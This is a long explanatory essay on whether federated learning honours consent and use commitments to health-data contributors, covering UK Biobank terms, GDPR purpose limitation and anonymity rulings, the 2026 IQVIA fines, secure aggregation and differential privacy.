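# Keeping use commitments to data contributors through federated AI pipelines

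## What contributors are promised, and how their data reach a shared model

Federated learning lets several data holders train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its records on its own machines. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model does. The server combines these changes into one shared model. Researchers at Google introduced the method for mobile phones in 2016. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since tried or proposed it for data they cannot or will not share.

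Those data usually come with terms. The contributor, who may be a patient, a volunteer in a health study or a company, provides them on the understanding that they will be used for certain purposes, stay anonymous or not be shared further. A custodian, such as a hospital or a biobank, is responsible for these use commitments. Advocates often present federated learning as a way to keep them, and for some commitments the argument is good. For others, it depends on whether one reads the promise as covering only the records or also anything made from them.

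### The promises, and who owes them

UK Biobank holds samples, measurements and health records from 500,000 British volunteers for research. It publishes the form the volunteers agreed to and the contract its researchers sign, so a reader can trace a promise from the form to the contract.

Some commitments limit the purposes for which data may be used. In UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006), volunteers give permission to store and use their information "for health-related research purposes", even after their incapacity or death. This permission is broad, but researchers receive a narrower one. Their institution must sign UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022), and clause 2.1.2 lets it use the data only for the one project that UK Biobank approved. European data protection law also imposes purpose limitation, which bars whoever collects data for one stated purpose from using them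 for an incompatible one. Other custodians start with narrower permissions. The *Standard Data Use Limitations* of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offer a choice of general research, health and medical research, or a single named disease, plus conditions such as "not-for-profit use only".

The promise of anonymity is in the information leaflet, which volunteers confirm they have read, rather than in the consent form. In the leaflet, UK Biobank wrote that researchers would use samples and information "in an anonymised form". Data are anonymous if nobody can identify a person in them by means that people are reasonably likely to use. Pseudonymised records carry a code in place of the name, and someone with the right extra information can still link them to a person. "De-identified" means only that somebody removed the direct identifiers, and doesn't specify whether a person could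 still be identified. UK Biobank is careful about this distinction with researchers. It tells them that they should not be able to re-identify anyone, forbids them to try (clause 4.5), and still requires them to treat the data as personal data.

Non-disclosure concerns who can see the data, whether or not the data identify anyone. UK Biobank reminds participants that it "agreed to protect your confidentiality". Clauses 4.6 and 4.7 of its contract with researchers implement part of this promise by requiring a researcher who accidentally identifies a participant to tell UK Biobank and nobody else.

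Three lesser commitments hang on these.

- **Withdrawal.** Volunteers may leave "at any time without giving any reason". UK Biobank offers three degrees of leaving, and only the last, "no further use", stops research on data it already holds. Researchers must then act on the withdrawal once UK Biobank notifies them (clause 4.4).
- **Retention.** When the contract ends, the institution must destroy the data it received. It may keep its results (clause 12.2.2).
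- **No onward transfer.** The institution may not "share, sub-license, disclose, transfer, sell, gift or supply" the data to outsiders (clause 2.2).

This contract is between UK Biobank and the institution, so the volunteers are not parties to it. Its remedies belong to UK Biobank, which can end access, demand destruction of the data, audit the institution after a suspected incident or ban its researchers. Under this contract, a volunteer whose data were mishandled would therefore depend on UK Biobank noticing and acting. The contract caps most of the institution's liability at the access fee, but not its liability for onward sharing or re-identification.

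Institutions also make promises to each other that don't concern patients. Clause 8.1 requires UK Biobank to keep secret whatever the applicant marks as confidential, which for a drug company might be a finding it has yet to patent. *Federated learning*, a study for the Open Data Institute (Shteyn, Kollnig and Inverarity, 2023), lists commercial sensitivity alongside privacy among the reasons organisations withhold data. In a federation of rival manufacturers, each firm is itself a contributor and wants its trade secrets protected.

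### From local records to one model

The standard procedure, federated averaging, comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). One round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current model to the participants it has picked for the round.
2. Each participant trains that model on its own records, in one or more passes.
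3. Each participant returns its model update, the change that training made to the parameters. (It can equally return the whole retrained model. The arithmetic comes out the same.)
4. The server averages the updates, giving each a weight in proportion to the number of records behind it, and adds the average to the model.

The next round starts from the new model. The average is weighted because, if every site takes a single training step over all its records, the result is exactly the step that one computer holding all the records would have taken. Taking more local steps saves communication but makes the match only approximate, and McMahan and colleagues relied on experiments to show that the method still works. It also matters that the sites start from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from the same parameters, the result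 performed better than either network, but averaging two that had started from different random parameters produced a bad model.

In this example, three hospitals share a model with a single parameter, which stands in for the millions in a real one. The table gives the terms on which each hospital's patients contributed their data.

| Hospital | Patients | Update | Patients × update | What the patients agreed to |
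|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | Heart research only |
| B | 300 | 0.4 | 120 | Any medical research, no commercial use |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 360 | Any use, with a right to withdraw |

The second-to-last column adds up to 500. Dividing that by 1,000 patients gives 0.50, which the server adds to the parameter. (An unweighted average would have been 0.40.) Hospital C accounts for 0.36 of the result, Hospital B for 0.12 and Hospital A for 0.02, but nobody could work out those shares from the 0.50 alone. Without Hospital A, the result would have been 480 / 900, or about 0.53. This correction is easy after one round but already harder after two, because B and C did their second round of training on a model that A's data had helped to shape.

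Hospital B's condition, "no commercial use", has two meanings. The European Genome-phenome Archive's *Data Use Ontology*, a list of machine-readable terms, has one code for data that only not-for-profit organisations may use and another for data that nobody may use for profit. Committees that decide on access have read the phrase both ways. We assume Hospital B's patients meant that nobody may use their data for profit.

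Hospitals are only one kind of participant. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-silo" federations of institutions, typically with 2 to 100 members, from "cross-device" federations of phones and other devices, with up to ten billion. Training a typical phone model uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round. The server cannot contact a particular phone, and each phone will probably take part only once in a task. Institutions are identified by name and can take part in every round.

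This changes the difficulties in keeping the promises. One phone's update can be hard to pick out among thousands of others, while a hospital's is one of a handful and recurs every round. However, hospitals can sign contracts with each other and check compliance. A phone's owner can switch participation off if the system offers the choice. Patients of Hospital A take no part in the decision, because the hospital judges on their behalf whether a given model counts as heart research.

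### Where each promise could fail

Suppose the three hospitals train and publish a model that predicts heart failure from routine records, and a company later adapts it to price life insurance.

During **local training** no record leaves any hospital, so the commitment against onward transfer holds. But local training can still break the commitment about what the data are used for. A server can send Hospital A a model for predicting dementia as easily as one for heart failure, and training the dementia model would break the hospital's promise to its patients. Hospital C has to exclude patients who have already withdrawn.

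The **update** is the first thing a contributor sends out, and it puts the promise of non-disclosure at risk. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to the founding paper that, with a simple enough language model, the non-zero entries in an update show exactly which words the user typed. According to the ICO's *Federated learning*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, the risk grows when an attacker can watch the model change over time or see a single participant's update. A server working with three hospitals can do both. To weight the average, the server must also learn that the hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 patients, and a hospital or drug company may regard such a count as a business secret.

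At **aggregation**, the participants can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a federation this small, the sum does not hide much from the members. If A and B share their contributions and know that C has 600 patients, they can subtract 20 and 120 from 500 and divide the remaining 360 by 600 to get C's exact update, 0.6. Aggregation also combines updates covered by three different sets of terms into one number that doesn't record any of those terms.

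**Release** gives outsiders access to the model. Anonymity and non-disclosure then depend on what someone can extract from its parameters or outputs. The chief formal defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one contributor's data can change the released result. Promises about retention become hard to keep, at least if they cover the model, because the hospitals can delete only their own copies.

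**Downstream use** means anything done with the model after training. The insurance company's use of the model to price policies conflicts with what A's patients agreed to, because it is not heart research, and with B's terms, because it is commercial. The purpose is acceptable to C's patients, but one of them may withdraw the following week. Hospital C can then delete the record and leave it out of future training, but the company's copy of the model stays the same. All of this can happen even if no patient record leaves its hospital. The company may not know that any terms existed, because it would need lineage, a record of which data went into the model and under which terms.

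### Does a promise about records bind the model?

Whether the insurance company's use breaks a promise, or merely disappoints some patients, is the main disagreement in this field.

One view is that a custodian keeps its promise to contributors if their records stay where they are and only aggregates leave. Medical research has always worked more or less like this. A team studies records under strict terms and publishes an average or a risk score, and nobody thinks the use of that number is limited to the purpose on the consent form. McMahan and colleagues also argued that an update is the minimum needed to improve a particular model, that the server has no reason to keep it after use, and that it can never contain more information than the raw data. The last point is true but offers little reassurance, because the raw data are everything that needed protecting. In *TechDispatch #1/2025*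 (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor likewise credits federated learning with reducing privacy risks, because raw data remain at the source. It also considers the method consistent with purpose limitation, but warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous.

UK Biobank's policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, comes close to this position. It lets researchers pass a trained model to third parties on any terms they choose, unless the model could reproduce participant-level data or serve as a substitute for them. It also classes the trained parameters as results data. Together with clause 12.2.2 of the contract, this seems to let a researcher keep the parameters after destroying the records used to train them.

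The other camp holds that a promise about how data will be used also covers whatever people make from the data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, propose limiting the training, use and transfer of a model to the purposes for which its training data were collected. In their example, psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings to a clinic to improve diagnosis. The clinic trains a model that detects depression from speech, and an insurer acquires it and runs it on callers to its hotline. They assume for the sake of argument that the data and the model are both perfectly anonymous, so no patient's privacy suffers, but the patients' donation is still used against people like them. They want new law because, on their reading, European data protection law does not stop the transfer of such a model.

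General-purpose models make the question more pressing. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) points out that technical limits, as well as consent, once restricted how recordings could be used. Models needed labelled data, so recordings labelled for seizures went into models of seizures. A model trained on brain recordings of every kind has no such limit, and its later uses may conflict with the spirit of what contributors agreed to.

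Like Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, NIH favours limits on trained models, but for a different reason. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes generative models trained on NIH's controlled-access genomic data, including their parameters, as derivatives of the data. Researchers may share these models only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and may not keep them when the project closes. NIH describes the restrictions as a temporary pause, imposed because models may memorise and expose their training data. If someone proved that a particular model leaks nothing, NIH's stated reason would no longer apply to that model, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's objection still would. Evidence about what updates and models reveal therefore bears on much of the dispute, but not all of it.

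*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a retrospective by builders of federated systems at Google, including McMahan, acknowledges that the systems of 2017 to 2020 offered no formal anonymisation, and that calling a system federated has never been enough to describe its privacy. The paper's new definition of federated learning gives participants control over which computations may use their data. This would let Hospital A refuse the dementia model, but it is less clear that it would let Hospital A object to the insurer, who never touches the data.

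Binding the model to every contributor's terms, though, can rule out uses that most patients agreed to. With the three hospitals, the shared model could be used only for non-commercial heart research, even though 600 of the 1,000 patients had agreed to any use. If a fourth hospital joined whose patients had agreed only to cancer research, a strict reading might leave the model with no permitted use.

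## What courts and regulators have ruled

In the European Union, Hospital A's patients have a data protection complaint about the insurer only if the model contains personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what anyone may do with personal data but does not apply to anonymous data. A trained model can be either, so the patients' position largely depends on how courts and regulators distinguish the two. In 2026, two regulators fined the health data company IQVIA after it claimed its data was anonymous.

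### How far a stated purpose reaches

Purpose limitation, in Article 5 of the GDPR, rules out only incompatible uses, and "incompatible" is a weaker word than "different". A custodian with a new use in mind, and with neither fresh consent nor a specific law to rely on, has to weigh several factors under Article 6(4):

- how closely the old and new purposes are linked
- the context of collection, including the custodian's relationship with the contributors
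- whether the data are sensitive, as health data are
- what the new use could do to the contributors
- what safeguards exist, such as encryption or pseudonymisation

The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in 2022 to Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider that had copied customer records into a test database while fixing a fault. The Court looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the purposes, and accepted that testing could have such a link with providing the service customers had paid for. However, Digi kept the copy for about a year and a half, until a hacker found it, and the Court held that a company may not keep a test database longer than the tests require.

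Using Hospital A's records to price life insurance would almost certainly fail. Pricing insurance has little connection to heart research, the patients gave their information to a hospital in confidence, and the new use could cost them money.

Article 5 of the GDPR treats further use of data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the custodian applies safeguards, such as using no more data than the research needs. Privately funded research can qualify. If the server sends Hospital A the dementia model, training it on data from patients who agreed only to heart research would break the hospital's promise, but the new purpose would not be incompatible under Article 5. The hospital would still need a legal ground for using health data. The patients' consent to heart research wouldn't cover dementia research, but a hospital that relied on a national research law instead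 could comply with the GDPR while breaking its promise.

All these limits apply only to personal data. The hospitals use personal data while they train the model, so they need a compatible purpose. If the finished model is anonymous, nobody needs a purpose to run, adapt or sell it. The insurer must still follow the GDPR when it enters an applicant's details into the model, but that protects the applicant, not Hospital A's patients. A contract could restrict how the model is used, but it would bind only those who signed it.

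### Who could identify a contributor

Under the GDPR, whether data is anonymous depends on the means of identification that anyone, not only the custodian, is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on cost, time and the available technology. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court of Justice added that a means is not reasonably likely if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate effort. As technology improves, a dataset that was anonymous when a hospital released it may not stay so.

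In 2014 the EU's data protection regulators jointly described three risks to check for when deciding whether data are anonymous. **Singling out** means isolating one person's record, for instance when only one patient in a district was born in 1950 and takes a certain drug. **Linkability** means connecting two records about the same person, which is easy if a code stays the same from one visit to the next. **Inference** means deducing a fact about someone, with significant probability, from other facts. If every man over 80 in a dataset has heart failure, anyone who knows that their 84-year-old male neighbour is in it can deduce his diagnosis. Data that resist all three risks are anonymous. If any risk remains, the custodian has to examine in detail whether someone could identify a person.

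Inference is an awkward criterion for deciding whether a model is personal data, because medical models are built to make inferences. The three hospitals' model will estimate the risk of heart failure for anyone whose readings a doctor enters, whether or not that person contributed data. Taken literally, the criterion would make every useful medical model personal data.

In September 2025, the Court of Justice also addressed whose ability to identify people counts, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank, and sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a code that only the SRB could match to a name. Five people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte.

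The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If Deloitte had no reasonable way to undo the coding, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. They were still personal data for the SRB, which had the names. The duty to tell people who will receive their data arises at collection and depends on whether the collector can identify them, so Deloitte's inability to identify the commenters would not excuse the SRB's failure to tell them about Deloitte.

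In a federation, the same update could therefore be personal data for Hospital A, which holds the records behind it, but not for the company running the server. The hospital would have to tell its patients about that company either way. The Court also noted that harmless-looking data can become personal when someone passes them to a recipient who has the means to identify people. An insurer with medical files on its customers might be such a recipient.

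The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, declined to presume that trained models are anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, written at the Irish regulator's request. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract that person's data from the model itself and that someone could obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. This test avoids the problem with inference because it covers only what a model reveals about the people it was trained on. It is still demanding, because a model with a low average rate of leakage fails if a few patients remain exposed.

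Anyone who claims that a model is anonymous has to document the claim. The Board's list of relevant evidence includes how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks. One such attack is membership inference, which tries to establish whether a given person's record was in the training data. Federated training does not by itself show that a model is anonymous, because the Board's test concerns the finished model, not where the records were kept.

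The Board also considered a developer that trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. If the developer can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that later use, and the unlawful training should not affect it. A company could therefore break the purpose limit in training, accept the penalty and keep using the anonymous model, unless the regulator orders it to delete the model. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts. It predates the SRB judgment and does not cover the compatibility test or the special rules for health data.

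In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the legal definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify anyone from it. The EU's data protection supervisor warned that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so negotiations on a final text could not start. The member states' version would also make it easier to train AI on sensitive data, with safeguards. The privacy campaign group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that this creates "massive loopholes for AI".

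### IQVIA's claim of anonymity

IQVIA analyses health data and runs studies for drug companies. Its French subsidiary has two large databases, one with data from about 14,000 pharmacies and the other with data from several thousand doctors. The French data protection authority, CNIL, had authorised both on conditions. On 26 May 2026 it fined the subsidiary €5 million for breaking those conditions. Tens of millions of people were affected, according to CNIL's *Health data* (2026).

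PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA EUR5M for health data warehouse breaches* (2026), a trade-press reading of the full decision, describes how the pharmacy records reached IQVIA. When a pharmacist recorded a sale, a module in the pharmacy's software extracted the prescription with the patient's year of birth and sex. It replaced the patient's health insurance identifier with a code, using a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same output. Two intermediaries then transformed the code again. IQVIA had no names, but it did have one lasting code per patient and could follow each patient's prescriptions over the years.

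In a poster for French pharmacies, IQVIA told patients that the data were pseudonymised and could not identify them. But for years the company treated the records as personal data in law and applied for CNIL's authorisations on that basis. In October 2025, a month after the SRB judgment, it began to argue that the data were anonymous because it could not re-identify patients except by impractical or unlawful means, an argument close to the wording of *Breyer*.

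CNIL's sanctions committee rejected the argument, partly because of IQVIA's role. Deloitte had only received coded comments, whereas IQVIA had designed the whole coding process and controlled it from the pharmacy onwards. The official presenting the case had also searched open Facebook groups for people with spinal muscular atrophy, a rare disease, and found names alongside treatment dates, prescriptions and places of care. According to PPC Land, these details were enough to identify a particular patient in the pharmacy database within minutes. The committee held that if even one patient can be identified this way, the whole dataset is personal data.

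France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, had already ruled similarly that February in a case about other health data companies. According to Inside Privacy's *France's Highest Administrative Court Upholds CNIL's Standard on Anonymization* (2026), the judges found that ordinary spreadsheet software and the companies' own code lists were enough to tie records to individual patients, and that it didn't matter whether the companies had ever tried to do so.

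The other breaches in the French case correspond closely to the commitments that contributors usually receive:

- **Purpose.** CNIL's permission to build the pharmacy database did not cover the studies IQVIA ran on it for its own account. For those the company relied on a CNIL standard that allows research without a separate permit if patients have received individual notice. Inspectors visited four participating pharmacies in Paris and found none giving notice. Charles Russell Speechlys' *First Sanction Against a Health Data Warehouse Controller* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the missing notices took away the legal basis for the studies. PPC Land reads the finding more narrowly, as covering only data from those four pharmacies.
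- **Refusal.** About 4,000 of the 14,000 pharmacies under contract had declined to supply data. The module extracted their customers' records anyway and sent them to the first intermediary, which was supposed to filter them out.
- **Withdrawal.** Patients in the doctors' database had a right to object, but IQVIA had no working procedure for it. As Charles Russell Speechlys explain, honouring an objection meant reversing the coding to find that patient's records.

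The last of these exposes a conflict between promising patients that they can withdraw and promising them anonymity. A custodian that can find and remove one patient's records can also identify that patient. If it gives up this ability in order to anonymise the data, it can no longer honour a withdrawal. A consent form that offers both needs to specify when anonymisation will end the right to withdraw.

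Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, reached the same conclusion about a different IQVIA database on 23 September 2026 and fined the company €7 million. The database covered about one million patients of 800 family doctors, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026). Again, each patient had a lasting code attached to diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and location data, and the company maintained that the data were anonymous. The database also held directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients, with health data for about 3,080 of them. IQVIA had set no proper retention periods, and some records went back to 2001, according to imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026).

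Rijo's *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (2026) reports that IQVIA commissioned an add-on to the doctors' practice software, which sent it patient records, and paid for the doctors' subscriptions. Drug companies received only aggregated reports, but IQVIA's offence lay in what it did with the records before producing those reports. The Garante held IQVIA responsible from the moment of collection, so the company could not treat the doctors as the responsible party. To continue, IQVIA must find a legal basis and inform patients within 120 days, or the doctors must anonymise the records themselves. The company reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026). In France, it had two months to appeal to the Conseil d'État.

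Neither case involved federated learning or a trained model, but the arrangement resembles a federation in that a central company writes software that runs on other people's machines and handles their patients' records. IQVIA did receive records, whereas in a federation no record reaches the coordinator's server. However, the Court of Justice held in 2018, in a case about Facebook pages, that an organisation can be jointly responsible for processing without having access to the data. Given these rulings, a coordinator who decides what the hospitals' computers will train, and for what purpose, would probably be held responsible for that training.

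The decisions are strong evidence of what counts as a breach. A detailed medical history linked to a lasting code is not anonymous, and the company that designed the coding is badly placed to argue otherwise. The decisions provide very little evidence of how common such breaches are. CNIL inspected in 2021, after a television programme prompted complaints, and ruled in 2026. It handled 539 applications for health data authorisations in 2025 alone, and a handful of inspections cannot show how many authorisation holders keep to their conditions. Enforcement Tracker's *IQVIA OPERATIONS FRANCE* (2026), an entry in a public database of GDPR fines, ranks the case among 270 in health care and 3,042 overall. Those figures are counts of penalties, so they depend on where regulators looked and how many regulators have the staff to look.

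Patients receive none of the money from the fines. CNIL cannot compensate people who complain, and the money goes to the French state. The Italian fine works out at about €7 per patient. The French fine works out at 25 cents per patient, based on the 20 million patients that IQVIA advertised.

### Whether the purpose should bind the model

IQVIA lost because the patients in its records could be identified. Had it anonymised the records properly, it could have used them for any purpose, including purposes the patients would have strongly opposed. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal is meant to prevent this by holding even an anonymous model to its stated purpose. A regulator would compare the purpose the developer declared with how an insurer is using the model, and would no longer need a Facebook search to show that a patient is identifiable.

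That comparison may be hard to make. A model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and a company can fine-tune it or train a new model on its outputs until little visible connection to the original remains. The insurer's regulator would see a pricing tool and have no reason to connect it to Hospital A. Purpose limitation for ordinary data has the same weakness, and nobody proposes abolishing it for that reason. A legal duty would at least allow a regulator to demand documents, and it would deter large companies that expect audits. But the French case took five years even with a known company, two registered databases and written conditions, and enforcement against the third owner of a modified model would be harder.

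A more serious worry is that a strict rule would hinder medical research, which advances largely by reusing results. A group studying kidney disease that wanted to start from the three hospitals' heart failure model would have to go back to 1,000 patients or begin again. Lawmakers could copy the GDPR's allowance for research into the new rule, but its effect would depend on the definition of research, which is broad and can include privately funded work. A broad allowance would again permit much of the commercial reuse, while a narrow one would block work that most patients would support.

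General-purpose models are the hardest case. A developer who has to declare a purpose for a model that summarises notes, answers questions and writes code will declare something like "assisting users", which forbids nothing. If regulators reject such declarations, they effectively ban training general-purpose models on any data collected for a specific purpose. A rule that lists forbidden uses has less of this problem, because "no insurance pricing" means the same thing for a general model as for a narrow one.

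### Rules that already restrict models or outputs

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation whose rules on reuse mostly apply from March 2029, will let researchers and companies apply for permits to use health records from across the EU. The regulation lists the permitted purposes, which include public health, official statistics, teaching and scientific research. Research expressly includes training and testing algorithms. The regulation prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm a person or group, set insurance premiums or loan terms, decide on job offers, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco or addictive goods. Permit holders who break these prohibitions can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

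So an insurer could not get a permit to train a pricing model on Hospital A's records, but the regulation might not stop it from buying one. Permit holders must work in a secure data environment and may take out only non-personal data, so a model must be anonymous before it can leave. The prohibitions are written for people who process data obtained under a permit. If a university lawfully trained and published a heart failure model, an insurer that used it would not have processed any such data. On this reading, the purpose limits stop applying once the model leaves the environment, much as they do under the GDPR. Patients can opt out of having their data reused, but an opt-out does not affect permits already issued.

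NIH's 2025 notice on genomic data places the restriction on the model itself, so the terms apply even if a researcher shows that the model is anonymous. The table shows how each approach would apply to the insurer.

| Rule | What brings a model under it | Could the insurer use the published heart failure model? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The model contains personal data | Yes, if the model is anonymous. Otherwise it needs a legal ground and a compatible purpose |
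| European Health Data Space | Someone processes data under a permit | It could not train the model under a permit, but could probably use an anonymous one |
| NIH notice | The model is generative and a researcher trained it on controlled-access genomic data | Yes, because a risk predictor is not generative |
| Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal | Someone trained the model for a stated purpose | No, unless insurance pricing was the stated purpose |

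The NIH notice covers more of a model's life cycle than the European rules do, but it applies to fewer models and binds only institutions that accept NIH's terms. It would also be awkward for a federation, because if one participant trained a generative model on NIH's controlled data, the others would receive a derivative of those data from the next round on. Every participant would therefore need NIH's approval before training began, and all would have to delete the model when the project closed, including hospitals whose own patients had placed no limit on its use.

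## What the proofs guarantee, and what they leave out

Differential privacy comes with a mathematical proof, which is unusual among the kinds of evidence that the European Data Protection Board lists for a claim of anonymity. Secure aggregation, the other main protection in federated learning, has one too. A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can do, but it covers only one precise statement and holds only under certain assumptions. The proof for secure aggregation covers what the server sees during training, and the proof for differential privacy covers how much the result depends on any one contributor, but neither covers what people use the model for.

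### Hiding an update inside a total

In the three-hospital example, the server needs the total of 500 but not the separate contributions of 20, 120 and 360. With secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its contribution and the other subtracts it. Suppose A and B agree on 7, A and C on −3, and B and C on 11, and in each pair the hospital whose letter comes first adds the mask.

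| Hospital | Contribution | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | + 7 + (−3) | 24 |
| B | 120 | − 7 + 11 | 124 |
| C | 360 | − (−3) − 11 | 352 |
| Total | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Masks this small would hide little, since anyone who saw the 24 could guess that A's contribution was about 20. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) starts from a scheme in which masks can take any value in a large range, and numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If they wrap at 1,000 and A sends 633, its contribution could be 20 with masks totaling 613, or 500 with masks totaling 133. All mask values are equally likely, so the server learns nothing about A's contribution from the 633 alone. The hospitals can mask their patient counts in the same way. The server then learns that there are 1,000 patients in all, but not that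 Hospital A has only 100.

If C loses its connection after agreeing on its masks, the messages from A and B add up to 148 instead of 140, because C's message isn't there to cancel the masks they share with C. Each hospital therefore splits the key to its masks into shares and gives them to the others, who can rebuild the key together if needed. But if C was only slow, and its message of 352 arrives after the server has rebuilt C's masks, the server can remove them and read C's value, 360. Bonawitz and colleagues solved this by having each participant add a second, private mask. The others will help the server remove either C's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

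*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) proves that the server learns nothing beyond the total. It describes a program that uses only the total to generate fake messages that no feasible computation could tell from the real ones. The server could therefore work out from the total anything it could work out from the real messages. The proof relies on standard assumptions in cryptography, because participants generate their masks from short shared keys rather than exchanging millions of random numbers. With 1,024 participants and about a million parameters, each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

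The less demanding version of the protocol assumes that the server follows the rules, though it may try to learn from the messages it receives. A stricter version also protects against a server that breaks the rules, for instance by sending hospitals conflicting information about who has dropped out. It requires participants to sign their messages and to have a reliable list of the other participants. Otherwise the server could invent every participant except Hospital C and collect all the shares of C's keys. Hospitals that already know each other can draw up such a list, but it is hard to make one for phones. Neither version checks that contributions are truthful. A hospital could send double its real value, and this would be hard to detect from the total.

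Masks don't stop A and B from subtracting their own contributions from the total to get C's 360. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a server and its accomplices learn no more than the sum of everyone else's contributions. When A and B are the accomplices, that sum is C's contribution. With 1,000 phones, two accomplices and the threshold that Bonawitz and colleagues set for this kind of collusion, the sum would cover at least 665 other phones.

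The proof also does not limit what someone can learn by comparing totals from different rounds. If C misses a round and A's and B's contributions barely change, the drop in the total is roughly what C would have sent. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that secure aggregation sets no overall limit on such leakage.

Totals over thousands of people can have the same problem. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), gives an example. In March, a professor publishes that 202 of her university's 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000. In April, a colleague publishes that the figure is 201 out of 3,004. Another student who knows that John, a first-year, left in between can deduce that his parents earn more than $350,000. Secure aggregation would not have prevented this, because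 it delivers exact totals.

### What epsilon allows an observer to learn

If the university had added a little random noise to each count, the professors might have published "about 205" and "about 200", and nobody could have told whether a wealthy student had left or the noise had changed. Differential privacy makes this idea precise. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain person's data and the other does not. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

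Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ. The allowance has to be tiny, because a hospital that published the full record of one randomly chosen patient out of 1,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,000.

When δ is zero, which makes the guarantee "pure", ε limits how much a result can raise an observer's odds that a certain patient took part. By Bayes' rule, seeing the result multiplies those odds by the probability of that result if the patient took part, divided by its probability if the patient did not. The definition caps this ratio at e^ε, so an observer who starts from even odds can reach a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) that the patient took part.

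| Epsilon | The odds grow by at most | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 17% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. But at an epsilon of 10, the limit is so high that the proof alone offers almost no reassurance, and confidence in the model has to come from testing. Nissim and colleagues suggest an epsilon between about 0.001 and 1, which many products exceed. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identification will be impossible. The definition of differential privacy does not support that claim at any useful epsilon.

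The limit applies to every person in the data, including the patient with the rarest disease. This fits the European Data Protection Board's test, which a model can fail by exposing only a few patients. However, the Board didn't specify in its opinion what epsilon would pass.

### Training with a guarantee

The usual method changes ordinary training in three ways.

1. **Clip.** Each patient's record pushes the model's parameters in some direction. The hospital caps the size of that push, say at 1, so a patient whose unusual record would have pushed by 30 now pushes by 1.
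2. **Add noise.** Removing any one patient can now change the total by at most 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 is enough to give an epsilon just under 1 for one round, with δ at 1 in 100,000.
3. **Keep count.** Each round releases another result and weakens the guarantee, so the developer tracks the accumulated loss and stops at a limit.

In the three-hospital example, noise of 5 on a total of 500 changes the shared update by about 1%. If Hospital A trained alone, the same noise on its total of 20 would change its update by about 25%. Small hospitals that want differential privacy therefore have a good reason to federate. Clipping also reduces accuracy, because it discards some of the information in unusual patients' records. According to the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), the loss can be greatest for small participants and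 rare categories. A model that protects patients with rare diseases, who need the protection most, may therefore be less accurate for them.

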